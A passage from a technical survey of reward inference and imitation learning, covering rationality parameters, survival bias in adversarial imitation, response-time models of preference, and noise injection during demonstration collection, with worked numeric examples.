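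People can also repeat the same error over time, which Boltzmann noise doesn't capture. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who takes the same slightly longer route to work four days in a row. A Boltzmann model with a known reward still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, they found that this model sometimes predicted real players no better than a random baseline. A model in which people choose a whole policy and stick to it predicted the players far better.

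Their experiments took the reward as known, but the same assumption affects reward inference. Suppose the longer route's reward is 1 lower than the shorter route's, and β is 1. Each trip along the longer route then multiplies the odds of the true reward, relative to one that values both routes equally, by 0.538. Treating four trips as independent multiplies the odds by 0.538⁴, or 0.084. If the person chose once and then followed a habit, the other three trips add almost no evidence, and the learner is far too confident that the routes are equally good.

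### Measuring beta

A learner can separate β from the reward if it knows part of the reward, such as the value of a payment. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 90 per cent of the time, but only 50 per cent of the time when the coffee comes with a dollar. The dollar lowers the log odds of choosing tea from 2.20 to 0, so β is 2.20 per dollar and the preference for tea is worth one dollar. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) derives an estimate of β from known payments in this way, assuming that people value money at face value.

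Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate β in a calibration phase. They tell a person the whole reward to pursue, record the person's choices, and pick the β that makes those choices most likely. The learner then uses that β to infer an unknown reward from new choices. In simulated grid worlds with noisy demonstrators, the estimated β worked about as well as the true β, and much better than the common default of β = 1.

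They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Under the true reward, the probability of choosing an option that is worse than another by 1 is at most exp(−β). This bound is 37 per cent for β = 1 and 0.005 per cent for β = 10, so a single slip can lead a learner with too high a β to reject the true reward. A learner with too low a β draws weaker conclusions and needs more data.

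Fitting β improved inference from myopic people and from people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, although neither bias is Boltzmann noise. It did not help with optimists, whose behaviour no single β described well across different rewards. Even when fitting β helped, a learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven real people in the same kind of grid world. For each of five known rewards, each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons between two paths. The researchers deliberately made the controls for the demonstrations slippery. To infer each reward, the learner used a β fitted to feedback on the other four. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting helped most when the learner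 could choose which kind of feedback to request.

Demonstrations and comparisons need different values of β, and β also affects which is more informative. A demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, so a very noisy person (low β) will often produce one that gives little information about the reward. A comparison offers only two paths, and the learner can select a pair for which the person's answer would help identify the reward. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons at low β.

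### When one beta is not enough

A single β also assumes that people's choices depend on the quantity in the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied people who compared short clips of a simulated car. The car loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. A three-move clip that collects a coin while driving away from the goal scores −2. A three-move clip that drives straight towards the goal without reaching it scores −3, although it shows better driving. If people consistently prefer the second clip because its decisions are better, a learner that assumes they judge by points will treat their preference as evidence that the second clip earns more points.

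Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answered instead of changing the model. People's answers came close to the chosen model when they saw the relevant totals on the screen or had been trained to judge by that model. Showing the totals requires already knowing the reward. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not others. In a follow-up that asked people to apply their training to a new task, the effect of training disappeared for one of the models, and the researchers attributed this to fatigue.

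Other researchers let β vary. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each question a separate β for every feature of the reward, so the learner can treat an answer as careful about one feature and random about another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward to people's choices between pairs of a language model's responses, then train the model to earn that reward. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate β for each of these choices.

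Horter and colleagues took questions that tend to trigger known errors of judgement and paired a correct response with a typically biased one. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased response three times out of four. With a single β, the inferred reward gap is (ln 3)/β in favour of the biased response. Changing β changes the size of that gap but not its direction, so no fixed value of β gives the correct response the higher inferred reward.

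They therefore had another language model estimate the probability D that each choice reflected a bias, and set

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. At three biased choices to one correct choice, the correct response comes out ahead only if its β is more than three times that of the biased one. The table shows how often the trained language model gave the correct response on a test set of 2,900 questions. Before training, it did so 42.4 per cent of the time.

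| Biased to correct choices in training | Fixed β = 1 | β set for each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The improvement depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. For the 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the share of correct responses was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55 per cent, the share was at most 1 point higher. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it systematically picked the wrong response. The method has not been tested with real annotators, whose errors may not match any bias on the list.

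## What reward inference concludes from waiting

An IRL method uses every recorded time step, including those in which the demonstrator does nothing. If reward accrues step by step, the time a demonstrator spends in a place affects the reward the method infers for that place. The corridor is simple enough that we can calculate this effect exactly.

### A higher reward for the place where someone lingers

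Suppose each step in cell s earns a reward r(s), whichever action the demonstrator takes, and there is no discounting. Under the maximum entropy model, one more idle step in cell s adds r(s) to a path's total reward, so it multiplies the path's probability by exp(r(s)). If the demonstrator waits with probability w, each extra idle step multiplies the path's probability by w. The model therefore fits the recording when

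exp(r(s)) = w, or r(s) = ln w.

The soft Bellman equations give the same result. Waiting leads back to the same cell, so Q(s, wait) = r(s) + V(s), and the probability of waiting is exp(Q(s, wait) − V(s)) = exp(r(s)).

If the demonstrator waits 50 per cent of the time in cell 3 and 10 per cent elsewhere, the inferred reward per step is −0.69 in cell 3 and −2.30 in every other cell. The inferred reward is 1.61 higher in cell 3 whatever the reason for the waiting.

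A longer pause brings the reward closer to zero but never above it, because w is always less than 1. An average of 84 idle steps before each departure gives a reward of −0.01. A cell in which the demonstrator never waits gets a reward of minus infinity, unless the learner limits the size of rewards.

Since all these rewards are negative, a planning program that maximises them still goes straight through the corridor. The error matters in a building with several routes. Three cells like cell 3 have a total reward of −2.08 and one ordinary cell has a reward of −2.30, so the program takes a detour through three cells where people linger rather than cross a single cell where they don't. If the demonstrator lingered in cell 3 because the floor was slippery, a robot using this reward would choose routes with slippery floors.

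This conclusion depends on giving each cell its own reward. If the reward instead has a single weight for idle steps, wherever they occur, the learner infers a reward of −1.50 for each idle step and doesn't rate any cell above another. The choice of features therefore determines whether the learner can treat a pause as evidence that a cell is rewarding.

### Discounting and the value of the exit

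With a discount factor γ, waiting has a second cost, because it delays everything that comes later. The value of waiting becomes Q(s, wait) = r(s) + γV(s), and setting exp(Q(s, wait) − V(s)) equal to w gives

r(s) = ln w + (1 − γ)V(s).

The last term is the value a demonstrator in cell s gives up by waiting one step. In the model, only a higher reward for being in that cell can explain waiting despite this loss.

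Suppose the demonstrator waits half the time in every cell, γ is 0.99, and reaching the exit is worth 100. Waiting and going are equally likely, so they must be equally valuable, which makes V equal to 100 in every cell. The inferred reward is −0.69 + 0.01 × 100 = +0.31 per step. The sign of the reward depends on the value of the exit, which the recording doesn't contain. If the exit were worth 50, the inferred reward would be −0.19 per step, and the model would fit the recording just as well.

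A positive reward does no harm if the planning program also uses γ = 0.99, because waiting forever is then worth 0.31/0.01, or about 31, while leaving from cell 5 is worth about 99. But without discounting, the program gains 0.31 from every extra step and can still collect the 100 later, so it waits forever. The same happens even at γ = 0.997, where waiting forever is worth 102 and leaving is worth 100.

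Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the ranking of paths when all episodes have the same length. If each episode lasts 100 steps, an extra 1 per step adds 100 to every path. In the corridor, where episode lengths vary, the same constant adds 5 to the shortest path and 50 to one that takes 50 steps, so it favours staying.

The constant would also be harmless in the corridor if it continued after the exit. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 100. A reward of +0.31 per step with an exit worth 100 is therefore the same as −0.69 per step with an exit worth 0, plus 1 for every step before and after leaving. The constant causes problems when the learner keeps it inside the corridor but drops it at the exit.

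### Survival bias

Survival bias is a learned reward's tendency to favour longer episodes because every step adds a positive amount. It is a common problem in adversarial imitation, where a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state and action came from the demonstrator rather than the clone. The clone's reward depends on this estimate and is often −log(1 − D), which is never negative.

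Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate the bias with three states: 1, 2 and a goal that ends the episode. The demonstrator goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the clone goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. A fully trained discriminator then gives these rewards:

- The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and half of the clone's, so D is 1/2 and the reward is ln 2 = 0.69.
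- The step to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and a quarter of the clone's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is ln 3 = 1.10.
- The step back from 2 to 1 never occurs in the demonstrations, so D is 0 and the reward is 0.

With γ = 0.99, the return is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the route with the loop. The direct route would have the higher return only if the reward for the step from 1 to 2 were less than about 2 per cent of the reward for reaching the goal, but it is 63 per cent.

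Further training does not remove the problem. If the clone copied the demonstrator perfectly, D would be 1/2 for both demonstrated steps, and each would have a reward of 0.69. The direct route would total 1.38 and the loop 2.04, so further training would move the clone away from the perfect copy.

The same bias can make a method look better than it is. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward, and the episode ends if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy with a discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned a reward of 0.69 and the demonstrations had no influence. The policy still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and outscored behaviour cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward represents the demonstrator's goal.

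The bias hurt learning most when the task had an end. Kostrikov and colleagues recorded people in virtual reality moving a simulated robot arm to one of three blocks, or pushing one block next to another. The policy trained with the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

They fix this by learning a reward for what happens after the episode ends. They add an absorbing state, which follows the last step of every episode and leads only to itself, and mark it with an extra input so the discriminator can recognise it. If the demonstrator always finishes, the absorbing state is common in the demonstrations and gets a reward too. In the three-state example with a perfect copy, every step on the direct route gets a reward of 0.69, including all the steps after the goal, for a total of 69.3. A loop now replaces one of those rewards with zero, which lowers the total to 68.6.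 With this change, the clone quickly learned both arm tasks from the human demonstrations.

### When ending the episode pays

The reward log D has the opposite fault. It is never positive, so every step lowers the clone's total reward, and the clone can lose less by ending the episode early. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this termination bias. It helps when reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode, but does harm when failure also ends it.

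They propose the neutral reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for steps that look like the demonstrator's and negative for others. They compare it with the positive reward, assuming a perfect discriminator. A clone one step from the goal earns R by finishing. With the positive reward, it can instead alternate forever between a wrong step that earns 0 and a right step that earns R, for a return of γR/(1 − γ²). This is better than finishing if γ is above 0.618, as it is in nearly all applications. With the neutral reward, each wrong step earns −R, so the same loop returns −R/(1 + γ), which is always worse than finishing.

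Jena and colleagues tested the rewards on five small grid tasks. Two end only when the clone reaches the goal, and one of those requires it to fetch a key first. The other three can also end in failure, when the clone opens the wrong door, opens two doors in the wrong order or touches lava. The table gives the success rates over 60 episodes.

| Reward | Reach goal | Key, then goal | Right door | Doors in order | Avoid lava |
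|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Absorbing-state repair | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The absorbing-state repair did worst at choosing the right door. Jena and colleagues suggest this is because all endings lead to the same absorbing state. If most of the return comes from being in that state, the clone gains little from ending the episode correctly. They tested their own version of the repair with a different training algorithm, so the figures don't directly measure the original method.

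The neutral reward did poorly on some other tasks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, scaling the scores so that 1 matches the demonstrator. The positive reward scored between 0.91 and 1.10 on every task. The neutral reward scored about 0 on three walking and hopping tasks and 0.32 on a fourth. In all four, the episode ends if the robot falls. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the clone from the demonstrator, so most steps earn a negative neutral reward, and the clone can reduce its total penalty by falling early.

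In the other two tasks, episodes have a fixed length, and all eight formulas scored within 0.04 of one another. The corridor calculation predicts this, because a constant can't change the ranking of paths of equal length. When the agent can end the episode, choosing a formula means making an assumption about whether longer episodes are better.

The problem is still current. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) notes that positive learned rewards can stop robots from finishing manipulation tasks, because completing the task ends the flow of reward. It describes a remedy for a method that derives its reward from the action probabilities of a clone. The reward grows without limit as the clone's predictions become more certain, so the method first sets a minimum variance for them, σ²_min. Apart from a small correction, the reward is then at most

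−0.5 log(πσ²_min/2),

where π is the number 3.14. For σ_min = 0.1, the limit is 2.08. Subtracting the limit from every reward makes them all negative, so the robot gains by finishing sooner. Like log D, such a reward suits tasks in which success is the only way to end the episode early.

### Searching that looks like liking

A demonstrator who is searching for something spends much of the time in places that turn out to be useless. In ultrasound scanning, an operator adjusts the probe's position and pressure until a clear image of the target appears, so most of the recorded images may come from the search. Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, point out that maximum entropy IRL treats images that appear often as valuable, so it can reward those seen while searching.

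Their alternative assumes that people generally improve their situation as they go. The method draws pairs of images from the same demonstration and labels the later one as better. It then fits a reward r so that an image at time t₂ beats one at time t₁ with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(r(t₂) − r(t₁)))).

The formula allows for exceptions, so the reward can dip during a demonstration. For example, if one kind of image comes later than another in 75 per cent of their pairs, its reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. The method also assumes that similar-looking images have similar rewards.

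In the corridor, this method would give each cell a higher reward than the one before it, because the demonstrator always visits the cells in order. A long wait in cell 3 adds pairs that include that cell, but cell 5 still comes later in every pair that contains both.

Burke and colleagues first tested the method in grid worlds with a hidden target, using five demonstrations in each of 100 random layouts. When the demonstrators went straight to the target, policies trained on the inferred rewards had an average return of 9.51 with ranking and 9.58 with maximum entropy IRL. When the demonstrators had to search for the target first, the average was 7.42 with ranking and 3.31 with maximum entropy IRL. Both methods used the same demonstrations and performed about equally well when these didn't include a search, which suggests that the searching caused maximum entropy IRL to fail.

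A stricter ranking method, which assumes that reward rises steadily during each demonstration, did even worse after searches, with a return of 2.77. An early visit to a good place or a late visit to a bad one contradicts that assumption, so it matters that the less strict method allows exceptions.

In the ultrasound test, an operator guided a robot arm by hand through 10 searches for a lump of putty inside a soft container of gel. The robot then ran 15 scans with the reward inferred by ranking and 15 with the reward inferred by maximum entropy IRL. A model fitted to 5,000 human comparisons of images rated the final images at 0.254 on average with ranking and 0.119 with maximum entropy IRL. The robot found the target consistently with the ranking reward, but often missed it or showed only part of it with the other.

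Searching may not fully explain this second result. Burke and colleagues note that ranking could draw on 50,000 pairs of images, while maximum entropy IRL treated the recordings as only 10 examples, one for each search. Ranking also assumes that the recordings improve over time, so if the operator put the probe away at the end of each one, it would learn to reward putting the probe away.

### A pause as a difficult choice

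People also pause because they are deciding what to do. Psychologists model this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person comparing two options accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough for one of them. After τ units of time, the evidence is

E(τ) = μτ + B(τ),

where μ is the difference in reward between the options and B(τ) is a random fluctuation with mean 0 and variance τ. The person chooses the first option if the evidence reaches a barrier at a, and the second if it reaches −a. The model gives

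P(first option) = 1/(1 + exp(−2aμ))

mean decision time = (a/μ) tanh(aμ), or a² if μ = 0.

The first formula is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 2a. The second adds information that the choice alone does not contain. The table uses a = 1.

| Difference in reward μ | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
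| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Slow choices therefore indicate near-indifference. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes experiments that found this pattern in choices between favourite colours, in choices between risky prospects, and even in judgements of which of two numbers is larger. It also mentions the odd consequence that people spend the most time on decisions where the least is at stake.

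Decision times help most when a preference is strong. Mistakes are then rare, so choices alone give little information about how strong the preference is, but the mean decision time still falls by a quarter between μ = 3 and μ = 4. If the learner codes the first option as +1 and the second as −1, dividing the average choice by the average decision time gives μ/a.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that as rewards get larger, a learner's error grows exponentially if it uses only choices, but polynomially if it also uses decision times. For a single pair of options with a = 1, the paper's formulas imply that a learner without decision times needs 1.8 times as many observations for the same precision at μ = 1, 34 times as many at μ = 3 and about 1,100 times as many at μ = 5. These figures assume that people follow the drift-diffusion model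 exactly.

Two other quantities affect how long a person takes. One is caution, a in the model. A person with a = 2 and a clear preference of μ = 1 takes 1.93 units of time on average, almost twice as long as an indifferent person with a = 1. A learner that compared their times directly would conclude that the cautious person was less certain.

The other quantity is the time a person needs to take in the options before weighing them. Recorded response times include it, so the learner has to subtract it. If the learner fails to subtract 0.3 units of this time, it infers a μ of 1.57 when the true value is 3, and 0.38 when the true value is 0.5. It therefore underestimates strong preferences more than weak ones.

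Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can reveal a preference without the drift-diffusion model or any other assumption about the shape of the noise. They assume only that people choose faster when they perceive a larger difference between the options. Someone who picks x over y 70 per cent of the time might still value y more on average, if x usually seems slightly better but y occasionally seems far better. Those occasional choices of y would then be very fast. We can infer a preference for x if, at every moment after the question appears, the person is at least as likely to have chosen x by then as to have chosen y.

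### Response times in reward learning

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) studies a learner that has a limited total time to find a person's favourite item by asking about pairs of items. The paper fits the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three real data sets and then simulates their answers. In all three, the learner picked the wrong item less often when it used both choices and response times than when it used choices alone. Response times helped when preferences were strong but made little difference when they were weak.

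A learner without response times could instead ask mainly about close pairs, where choices are more informative. This did worse in the simulations, partly because people take longer over close pairs, so the learner can ask fewer questions. Failing to subtract the time people spend taking in the options from their response times made little difference. The task was only to find the best item, which doesn't require accurate estimates of how much better one item is than another.

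Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used real response times from people. Their network receives a few of a person's choices and predicts the next ones without further training. The data came from 42 people choosing between options that each gave them one of two foods at random. For people unlike those in the training data, adding response times raised accuracy from 58.1 to 60.5 per cent with 4 example choices and from 63.1 to 70.5 per cent with 16.

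In simulations with a simplified network, using response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of people from 78.3 to 89.1 per cent, but lowered it on familiar kinds from 93.6 to 87.8 per cent. In the food data, accuracy on familiar kinds did not fall. Sun and colleagues caution that response times may be hard to collect reliably in practice.

Comparisons of language-model responses are a harder case, because annotators must read long texts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of response times, and only within groups such as a single annotator's answers, to avoid mistaking a slow reader for an indifferent one. It trains the reward model to give a larger reward difference to pairs the annotator decided faster. With simulated times, it matched a model trained only on choices while using 61 to 83 per cent of the data.

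This advantage disappeared with real response times. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a data set of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, and found that response times were not a useful signal of preference strength. One likely reason is that the workers also rated the strength of each preference and wrote justifications, so the recorded times included much more than the decision. Agreement between the four annotators of each pair was a better measure of strength, and using it raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

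Real response times have therefore helped with short, simple choices but not yet with long texts. Sawarni and colleagues also report gains on pairs of generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the response times.

### Two readings of the same pause

Suppose the corridor now forks after cell 3 into two branches, each with its own exit, and the demonstrator again waits half the time in cell 3 and a tenth of the time in each other cell. Maximum entropy IRL with a reward for each cell assigns cell 3 a reward 1.61 higher per step than the others. Under the drift-diffusion model, the pause indicates that the demonstrator finds the two branches about equally good, and it gives no information about cell 3 itself.

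The difference between the two readings matters most when both branches are bad. If both are flooded, a person may stand at the fork for a long time before choosing one. Under the first reading, the robot assigns the fork a higher reward, so it might make a detour to reach it. Under the second, it infers that it doesn't matter much which branch it takes, but it can't infer that both are bad, because the decision time depends only on how much the branches differ in value.

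More observations could help distinguish the two explanations. If the demonstrator pauses because the choice is hard, closing one branch should shorten the pause, whereas someone who likes cell 3 would still linger there. A demonstrator who finds the choice hard should also take each branch about equally often. If the demonstrator always pauses and then always goes left, near-indifference is a poor explanation, although great caution could still explain this behavior.

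The two models also predict different pause lengths. With a constant chance of waiting, the most common pause length is zero steps, and longer pauses are progressively less likely. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence takes time to reach a barrier, so very short pauses are rare and most cluster around a typical length. A learner could detect this difference if the time steps were much shorter than the time a decision takes.

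The response-time studies also had the advantage of presenting two known options at a known moment. A recording of someone steering a robot doesn't show when they began to deliberate or which options they considered. Cowling's demonstrations began with an idle period, when the operator may just have been getting ready, since the task was the same every time. Maximum entropy IRL would treat that wait as a preference for the start pose, and the drift-diffusion model would treat it as a sign of a hard choice.

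## Noise added while demonstrations are collected

A demonstrator who does a task well rarely shows how to recover from a mistake. The recordings cover only the states that good behaviour leads to, so a policy trained to copy them has no example to follow if it drifts into other states. Researchers therefore sometimes add noise to the demonstrator's actions. The noise pushes the demonstrator off course, and the recordings then include how the demonstrator recovers.

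In the drone example without wind, the pilot's intended movement is still a = −0.5s, which halves the distance to the line every second. A drone that starts 4 metres away is within 4 millimetres of the line after ten seconds and stays there. If a recording starts with the drone directly above the line, every position and movement in it is 0. Every rule of the form a = −ks fits this recording perfectly, including k = 0, which never corrects the drone's position, and k = −0.1, which steers away from the line. With k = −0.1, a displacement of 1 millimetre grows by a tenth every second and reaches almost 14 metres after 100 seconds.

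Suppose software adds a random movement, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, to each of the pilot's commands. The next position is then 0.5s plus the random movement, so the variance v of the position settles where v = 0.25v + 0.01. This gives v = 0.0133, a standard deviation of about 0.115 metres. The recordings now include the pilot's corrections from positions on both sides of the line, and only k = 0.5 fits them.

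Disturbances add little if the demonstrations already cover the states the clone will reach. In the corridor, for example, changing some "go" actions to "wait" doesn't take the demonstrator to any new cells.

### Which action to store

The software can store either the intended action or the executed one. If it stores the intended action, the drone data satisfy a = −0.5s exactly, and a single position off the line is enough to find the correction.

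If the dataset stores the executed action, every label includes the disturbance. The estimated correction is still right on average, because each disturbance begins after the drone has reached the recorded position. But its standard error after N steps is 0.1/(0.115√N), so reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 7,500 steps.

Storing the executed action causes a larger error when the noise is time-correlated. If each injected disturbance lasted two seconds, a clone trained on executed actions would learn a correction of only 0.25, just as it did with two-second gusts. Training on the intended actions would still give 0.5, because the pilot's command depends only on the position.

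*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) compares executed and intended actions as training labels on HalfCheetah, the simulated walking robot. The strongest noise changed each of the robot's six controls by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Clones trained on the executed actions failed badly. Clones trained on the intended actions from equally noisy demonstrations did better than clones trained on demonstrations without noise.

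### Fitting the noise to the clone's errors

The experimenter also has to choose the strength and direction of the noise. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) proposed making the noise resemble the trained clone's errors, so that the demonstrator visits the states the clone will reach.

They justify this with a bound on covariate shift. Score each step by how far the clone's action is from the demonstrator's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let J be the total over an episode of H steps. J has one average in the states of the disturbed demonstrations and another in the states the clone reaches on its own. The difference between these averages is at most

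H √(KL/2),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the disturbed demonstrator's episodes from the clone's.

If a demonstrator in the corridor always goes and a clone waits 5 per cent of the time, the divergence without noise is infinite, because the demonstrator never produces an episode with a wait. If software turns 5 per cent of the demonstrator's "go" actions into "wait", the two distributions are the same and the divergence is zero.

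With only 1 per cent noise, the divergence is about 0.041 per step, which gives a bound of 0.64H over 20 steps. Over 100 steps the bound is 1.44H, which is useless because J can't exceed H. The bound is therefore more helpful for choosing the noise than for predicting the size of the covariate shift.

The experimenter can't know the finished clone's errors before collecting the data, so DART works in rounds:

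1. Collect demonstrations with the current noise and store the intended actions.
2. Train a clone on all the demonstrations so far.
3. Measure the clone's errors on demonstrations kept out of its training, and give the noise the same covariance. The noise then pushes hardest in the directions in which the clone errs most.
4. Scale the noise up or down to match the error expected of the final clone, and return to step 1.

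If an early drone clone has learned a correction of 0.3 instead of 0.5, its error at position s is 0.2s. If the positions have a standard deviation of 0.115 metres, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.023 metres. The next round uses noise of that size unless step 4 changes it.

Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four simulated walking and running robots, with trained programs as demonstrators. They compared it with DAgger, an earlier method in which the clone acts and the demonstrator labels the states it reaches. DART matched DAgger on all four robots, while behaviour cloning without noise did worse on two. On Humanoid, the most complex robot, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise reduced the demonstrator's reward during data collection by only 5 per cent. DAgger had to run partly trained clones that earned over 80 per cent less than the demonstrator,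 and running such clones could be dangerous on a real robot.

They then asked four people to teach a real robot to push objects aside in a cupboard and reach a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 demonstrations without noise, then 30 more under each of three conditions.

| Noise in the last 30 demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (behaviour cloning) | 49% |
| 3 times the variance of the first clone's errors | 79% |
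| 6 times the variance of the first clone's errors | 72% |

The best result was a gain of 30 percentage points over behaviour cloning, which Laskey and colleagues describe as a 62 per cent improvement. They suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the demonstrators. Their theory assumes that the demonstrator's policy stays the same when noise is added, but someone whose arm keeps slipping may become hesitant or react late.

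DART also assumes one best action in each state. If a driver steers −1 or +1 around an obstacle with equal probability, a clone trained with squared error steers 0, which is wrong by 1 every time. DART would then inject noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the driver's own steering.

*Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Oh, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by estimating a mixture of policies together with the noise, so that the noise reflects the error around each good action instead of the distance between good actions. The paper tests the method on a robot arm that swept objects off a table, where the order of the objects didn't matter, and reports that it learned better and more safely than methods without the mixture or without the noise.

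### How fast errors can grow

The classical worst-case argument, in which the lost reward grows at most with H², depends on how often the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator. This count is useless when actions are continuous. A drone clone with a correction of 0.499 instead of 0.5 makes a tiny error at every position except 0, so it is counted as wrong almost all the time.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small errors can grow exponentially instead. A one-dimensional example from their paper shows how. Let the next state be

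x′ = ξρx + u,

where u is the action, ρ is a known number greater than 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1, but the learner doesn't know which. The demonstrator cancels the first term perfectly, so the recordings stay at x = 0 and contain no information about ξ.

A clone that responds with u = kx multiplies any error by k + ρ if ξ is +1, and by k − ρ if ξ is −1. Whatever k is, one of these factors is at least ρ in size. With ρ = 1.2, an error of 1 millimetre can therefore grow to about 9 metres in 50 steps. A single push away from zero during a demonstration would solve the problem, because the direction of the demonstrator's correction would reveal ξ.

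In one dimension, a clone can avoid this growth with a more complicated policy, such as one that remembers earlier states. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that with enough dimensions, no method that learns only from clean recordings can avoid it in the worst case. The error in execution can be about 2^H times the error on the demonstrator's states, until it reaches a fixed limit. This result also applies to IRL methods that cannot practise in the environment.

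A clone's error can grow exponentially even in a system that recovers from disturbances by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two such systems, each with a demonstrator whose corrections would make the other system unstable. The recordings look the same for both, so the learner can't tell which corrections are safe. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but wouldn't match the demonstrator. Any smooth clone that chooses a single action for each state, or adds the same random noise in every state, therefore has an error in one of the two systems that grows at least as fast as 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130.

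In a simulation of this construction, the clone's error on demonstrations held out from training fell as training went on, while its error when executed rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system dampened them. Clones that executed action chunks avoided the exponential growth.

These worst cases depend on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. A learner that knew this could consider only policies that keep the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrator's states are spread out enough, and they mention injected noise as one way to spread them.

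### How much noise helps

Zhang and colleagues prove that injected noise can solve the problem even in systems that are unstable without control. They add a random disturbance of size up to σ to each executed action, store the intended action, and combine these recordings with an equal number of clean ones. Apart from constants, the clone's total squared deviation from the demonstrator's path is then at most

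H × E/σ²,

where E is the clone's squared error on the combined recordings. The bound grows in proportion to H instead of exponentially.

The clean recordings are important because noisy ones can miss the path the demonstrator would follow without noise. This happens when an action has many dimensions, because random disturbances then almost never cancel out. Two smooth policies can agree everywhere in the noisy recordings and still differ on the clean path by an amount proportional to σ². A single clean demonstration would reveal this difference, which might not show up in any number of noisy ones. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting error drift.

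Without clean recordings, drift therefore limits how strong the noise can usefully be. If we ignore the factor H and set all the constants to 1, the squared drift adds σ⁴ to the bound, which becomes E/σ² + σ⁴. For E = 0.0001, the bound is lowest at σ ≈ 0.19, where it is about 0.004. Clean recordings remove the σ⁴ term, so σ can be larger. At σ = 0.5, the bound is then 0.0004.

The proof assumes that the demonstrator can recover from the disturbances and that the policies and dynamics are smooth. It also requires the noise to stay below a limit, which is lower when the policies and dynamics change more sharply. Tasks with sudden contact may break the smoothness assumption, and Zhang and colleagues warn that random noise may be undesirable for delicate manipulation.

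Unlike DART, this method needs only one round of data collection and uses noise of equal strength in every direction. The noise doesn't need shaping because it pushes the state furthest in the directions in which the clone's errors would grow fastest. The recordings therefore contain the most corrections where the clone needs them most. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the method worked about as well as DAgger and DART, or better.

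Laskey and colleagues found that equal noise in every direction did poorly, but they fixed its standard deviation at 1 in every control. This was more than twice as large as the strongest noise that Zhang and colleagues used on HalfCheetah. The poor results may therefore have come from the amount of noise rather than the lack of shaping.

Action chunks are an alternative to noise injection if the robot is stable without continual correction. Many arms are, when a built-in controller holds them at each commanded position. On a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks raised success considerably. Chunks made performance far worse on HalfCheetah, which has no such controller. Noise injection suits less stable systems like this one, but it requires new demonstrations.

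### Variation without new demonstrations

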